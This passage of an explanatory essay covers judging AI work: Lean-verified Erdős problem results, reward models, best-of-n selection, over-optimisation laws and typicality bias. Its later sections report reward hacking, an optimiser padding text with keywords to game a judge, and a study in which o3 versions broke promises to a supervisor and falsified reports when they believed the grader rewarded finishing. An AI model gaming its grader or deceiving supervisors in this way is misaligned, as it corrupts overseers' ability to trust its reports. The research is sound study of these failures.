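An entry can move from the first category to the second whenever someone finds an old paper. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) shows that earlier solutions can be common. It describes a run in which an AI system worked on problems that papers had described as open, mostly about infinite-dimensional spaces. The system classified 126 of its results as full solutions. It found that the literature already answered another 140 problems and implied the answers to 116 more.

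### Correct, new and important

Computers can settle correctness almost completely if someone writes the proof in a formal language. Lean, the best-known system for this, checks every step by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust a model's opinion of the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. An AI system settled two versions of Erdős problem 741, which concerns the density of a set of numbers, but a third version, based on another reading of "density", remained open.

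*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to check proofs, a nearly perfect standard for correctness, but relies on one expert's opinion for importance. Bloom selected 68 open conjectures whose solutions, in his judgement, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field if a person had found them. He calls the choice very personal and subjective.

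With a budget of $300 each, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more, including Erdős problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ are one such set, and Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that N can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

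Bloom had earlier criticised using his website to measure AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous and had been the subject of many papers. A grader that checked only the proofs would give the same mark to correct proofs of the obscure problems and the famous ones.

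A solution to a famous open problem may only make a small change to an existing method, and Adamczewski and Bloom say experts can need considerable time to tell whether it contains a significant new idea. GPT-6 Astra produced six disproofs of another conjecture, problem 74, and after a first look they think these contain three distinct arguments. Lean accepted all six, but it only checks that each proof is correct and can't be used to determine how many distinct ideas they contain.

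The high agreement between model graders and olympiad medallists doesn't show whether models can judge originality either, because both were deciding whether a proof was complete. First Proof's referees assessed novelty and citations as well as correctness, and found that the systems often cited the literature wrongly. Three systems solved one of its problems by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar case. The proofs answered a new question, but a referee who knew the earlier paper could see how much of the method was old.

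## When a judge's score becomes the training target

When developers use a model judge's scores to train another model or to select among its outputs, one mistake by the judge can affect everything that model produces, whereas a mistake in grading finished work affects only that piece. A judge that is accurate enough for comparing averages can be far too inaccurate to serve as a reward model.

### Fitting a reward model

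Developers usually start with a language model and alter it to score a text with a single number instead of continuing the text. They then train it on pairs of texts in which someone preferred one to the other. The Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), turns the two scores, a and b, into the probability that the first text wins, as it does for LitBench's judges. If text A scores 2.0 and text B scores 0.5, A has an 82% chance of winning. The training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. It is 0.20 if the person preferred A and 1.70 if the person preferred B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, so an unexpected verdict changes the scores much more than an expected one.

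The probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A score therefore measures how a story compares with other stories, not whether it is good. The reward model will also score kinds of text that are missing from its training pairs, even though the pairs contain no information about them.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train the language model, making high-scoring kinds of text more likely. The cycle of writing, scoring and training repeats many times, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

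### Picking the best of a hundred drafts

A weak judge can still identify which of two models is better on average. Suppose its scores correlate with true quality at 0.35, and model A's stories are on average one standard deviation better than model B's. If the judge scores one story from each model, it scores A's higher about 60% of the time. If it scores 100 stories from each, A's average will be higher about 99% of the time, because most of the judge's errors cancel out, assuming they don't systematically favour either model.

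Selection keeps a single draft, so the judge's errors don't cancel out. The draft with the highest score is often one the judge overrated. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a draft that scores x standard deviations above average is expected to be r times x standard deviations above average in true quality. The highest of 100 random scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.35, the expected gain in true quality is 0.35 × 2.51, or 0.88 standard deviations. The table shows the expected gain in true quality, in standard deviations.

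| Drafts to choose from | Perfect judge | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.13 |

The highest correlation that Bao and colleagues found between an off-the-shelf judge's scores and scientists' ratings of hypotheses was 0.35. Using such a judge to choose the best of 100 drafts gains about as much quality as using a perfect judge to choose from three. Single scientists' ratings are noisy, so the judge's correlation with their shared view may be about 0.6, which would make the gain from 100 drafts about 1.5 standard deviations of quality.

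Selection always helps in this model, even with a poor judge. Each additional draft adds less, but the expected quality of the chosen draft never falls. This result depends on the judge's errors being random noise that follows a bell curve.

### A style that the judge overvalues

Errors do more damage when they follow a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose readers enjoy a few similes in a short story but tire of too many, so k similes add 0.5k − 0.05k² points to its true quality. The people who rated the training pairs saw only stories with at most three similes. In that range, more similes were always better, so a reward model could easily learn to add half a point for each one.

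| Similes in the story | Points from the reward model | True value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | −10.0 |

The reward model would look accurate on new stories like those in its training data. But as a writer model learned to use more similes, its stories would improve until they had five similes and then get worse, while their scores kept rising. Best-of-n selection can do only limited harm, because it chooses among stories the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can do much more harm, because once stories with five similes are common, some will have seven, and training will favour those.

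*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. It defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. In practice, nobody can observe the three parts separately, so nobody can tell from a rising score which part is rising.

### Measuring over-optimisation

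The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate thousands of outputs at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

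They measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 100 drafts gives 3.6 nats and a d of 1.9. The gold score closely followed this curve:

Gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The similes have the same kind of curve, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then successfully predicted the results for n = 60,000. The results for reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

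More labelled comparisons led to better gold scores, but fewer than about 2,000 hardly helped. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited the damage without improving the best result the reward model could produce, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when models learned directly from preference pairs. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, perhaps because the models exploited other features instead.

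In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculated how much additional labels can help. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, using the best value of n for each reward model. The predicted curve fitted very well, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

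If the gain were proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. The exact formula is uncertain, since a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but both curves flatten quickly. Aouad and colleagues compare the task to picking the best of a series of random draws from a bell curve. The selection table shows similarly slow growth, with the increase from 100 drafts to 1,000 adding less than the increase from 4 to 20.

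Both experiments used a model in place of human judges, so they show that training a model on a small reward model's scores can lower its score from a larger one, but not how quickly professional writers would notice a decline. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied creative writing directly, using a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories. The researchers identified over-optimisation when the reward kept rising but the score on an outside creative-writing benchmark fell. A model also scores that benchmark, so this method would miss any fault that both the reward model and the benchmark's judge score highly.

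### Typicality bias

A reward model can also learn a bias that its human raters share. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar text because it is easier to process, and that this preference helps explain why assistants give similar answers. When the researchers asked a model several times for a joke about drinking, it kept producing versions of the same pun about scientists who don't trust atoms.

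Human raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful in a test of 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers to the same question. The raters had marked the two answers in each pair as equally correct. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, or about a 59% chance instead of 50%.

A few lines of algebra show what training does with this preference. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, and u(y) the answer's true usefulness. If raters also like familiar text, the reward is:

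r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible new model gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward gives:

p(y) × e^(u(y)/β) × p(y)^(α/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them, and its exponent is greater than 1. Suppose three equally good jokes have original probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α is twice β. The exponent is then 3, and the new probabilities are 89%, 11% and 0.4%. Among equally good answers, training therefore favors the most familiar one. Such ties are common in creative work because a prompt can have many good answers.

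The researchers' estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, have to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before they can be used in this exponent, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 becomes about 0.003, and with β at 0.1 the exponent would be about 1.03. The bias could still have a large effect. With that exponent, a 200-token answer that is 0.4 nats per token more predictable than an equally useful rival of the same length would become about ten times as common relative to that rival as it was before training.

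Some of the raters' preference for familiar text may have been a preference for clarity, which makes a chatbot's answer better. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing tends to be more predictable. The test also doesn't show how strongly people prefer familiar text in fiction, or whether professional writers share that preference.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's stories also suggest that preferences are not the whole cause. Most of the drop in surprise came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Those examples could have passed on the bias if they came from assistants already trained on human preferences, but preference training itself did not make these stories more predictable to an outside model.

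*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that training on examples doesn't always narrow a model's answers. Depending on the model and the data, the answers can even be more varied than the target. But it agrees with Zhang and colleagues that a reward model fitted perfectly to ratings with a typicality bias would keep that bias, and that collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove it.

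### Selecting edited drafts

The best evidence that a reward model can improve writing comes from a test with little optimisation. Chakrabarty and colleagues used their Writing Quality judge, trained on professional editors' changes, to choose among revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the same models trained to edit then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded any revision that the judge scored below the original.

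Nine professional writers, three per piece, ranked three versions of each piece: the first draft, a random revision that had passed the judge's filter, and the revision the judge scored highest. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the first draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the highest-scoring revision. Selecting the highest-scoring revision therefore helped more than editing did, and some of the random revision's advantage over the first draft may also have come from the filter.

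The writers' overall agreement with the judge was 66%, rising to 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point on its ten-point scale. An individual writer agreed with the judge 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was more than three points. The size of the gap was therefore useful for deciding how far to trust the judge.

The judge's scores also responded sensibly to small edits. When the researchers applied an editor's changes to a paragraph one at a time, each change raised the median score by about 0.2, even though the judge had been trained only on unedited and fully edited versions.

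This is good evidence for using the judge to choose among 20 revisions of one draft, which resemble its training data. It doesn't show what would happen if a model trained against the same judge for thousands of steps. The judge mainly learned which faults editors remove from machine prose, so a writer model might learn to avoid those faults and still write nothing original.

### Training a model to propose research

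Tong and colleagues used a judge's verdicts to train a model called Scientific Thinker. Given a paper's title and abstract, it writes several follow-up ideas, each also as a title and abstract. Scientific Judge, which they had trained to predict citations, then compares every pair of these ideas. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They trained Scientific Thinker on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025.

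The researchers compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea had more potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter model won 81.5% of comparisons and the 4-billion-parameter one won 76.5%. On papers from August to December, the figures were 83.0% and 76.0%.

Most of this gain remained when the researchers trained the larger Thinker against an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model instead of the citation-trained judge. It still won 73.0% of comparisons on the earlier papers and 70.5% on the later ones, so training the judge on citations added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points. The rest came from training against a model judge of any kind, which may have improved the ideas or just made them more appealing to other models.

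The evaluation can't distinguish between these because it relied entirely on model judges. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no scientist rated the ideas and nobody carried them out. The three judges came from other developers, which rules out that the Thinker had only learned the quirks of Scientific Judge. But model judges can share preferences that experts don't have, as happened with GPT-5.5's research questions. The Thinker also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those same three models were the judges.

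The format also gives a model an easy way to raise its score. An abstract for research that nobody has done can promise almost anything, but Scientific Judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers, which had to have some results to report. In the one example of its reasoning that the researchers published, the Thinker brainstorms titles and plans what the abstract must include. A good test would have scientists compare the ideas blind and then carry out a random sample of them, as Si and colleagues did with earlier AI ideas.

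### Models that aim at the grader

The model that overuses similes need not have learned that a judge exists, because training makes simile-heavy stories more common either way. A more capable model might work out what its grader scores highly and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports evidence that reinforcement learning encourages this. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

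The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The conflict matters because, if the documents had described only what the grader preferred, a model might have inferred that its developers wanted the same thing and followed the grader's preference for that reason.

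Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. The main change came when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. It then became mostly honest, even though the same documents said leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

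Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding habits, such as choosing between single and double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader over users or leadership, while its choices between users and leadership changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

This is good evidence about one model's behaviour on coding tasks, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Nobody has run the same experiment on fiction or research ideas. If the result carried over, a model writing fiction might produce safe, polished stories for a grader it predicted would reward them and stranger ones for a grader it predicted would reward originality. Its scores would then partly measure how well it predicted what the grader would reward.

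### Fresh labels, held-out judges and abstaining

The most direct remedy is to have experts rate what the model writes now, then retrain the judge. Ratings of stories with ten similes would quickly correct a mistake that a thousand more ratings of stories with two similes would leave in place. Aouad and colleagues' discouraging curve applies to comparisons chosen in advance, and they leave choosing new comparisons during training to future work. New ratings may therefore help more than their results suggest, but this is still a guess.

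It also matters who provides the labels. Bao and colleagues' judge, trained on scientists' ratings, predicted new ratings of novelty much better than leading general-purpose reward models did. General readers would be a poor source of labels for a developer who wants to please professional writers, because the two groups often prefer different prose. Even expert labels would pass on any typicality bias the experts had.

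Developers can also keep one judge out of training and stop training when the scores it gives begin to fall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows why this check needs new material. A judge adjusted to match human labels 80% of the time on a small set of software projects matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set. In the same project, an automatic optimiser raised one judge's scores by filling every explanation with keywords that judge scored highly, which added no meaning.

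A held-out model judge would have exposed the keywords only if it didn't also give text containing them higher scores. If it favoured similes even half as strongly as the training judge did, its score would rise along with the training reward. Experts are a safer check, and they don't need to read much. A hundred blind comparisons of a model's old and new versions would estimate the new version's win rate to within about 10 percentage points.

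Other remedies change the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* has a large model look for exploited patterns during training and add a penalty for each. In a counselling task, the model found 20 and later retired some of them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that keep rare but good answers in the training data or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. These methods address the narrowing more directly, but they still need a way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

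The evidence for letting a judge abstain is clearest when it is used to select drafts. A publisher using the Writing Quality judge could accept its choice when two drafts' scores differed by more than three points and ask an editor when they differed by less than half a point, because the judge was barely better than chance on pairs that close.

Watching for small gaps between scores would do little against over-optimisation, because a judge can be most confident when a model is exploiting it. In the invented example, a story with 20 similes beats one with five by 7.5 points, although readers would much prefer the one with five. Disagreement among several reward models is a better warning sign, and Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. But reward models trained on the same ratings could all learn to prefer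 similes, in which case they wouldn't disagree.
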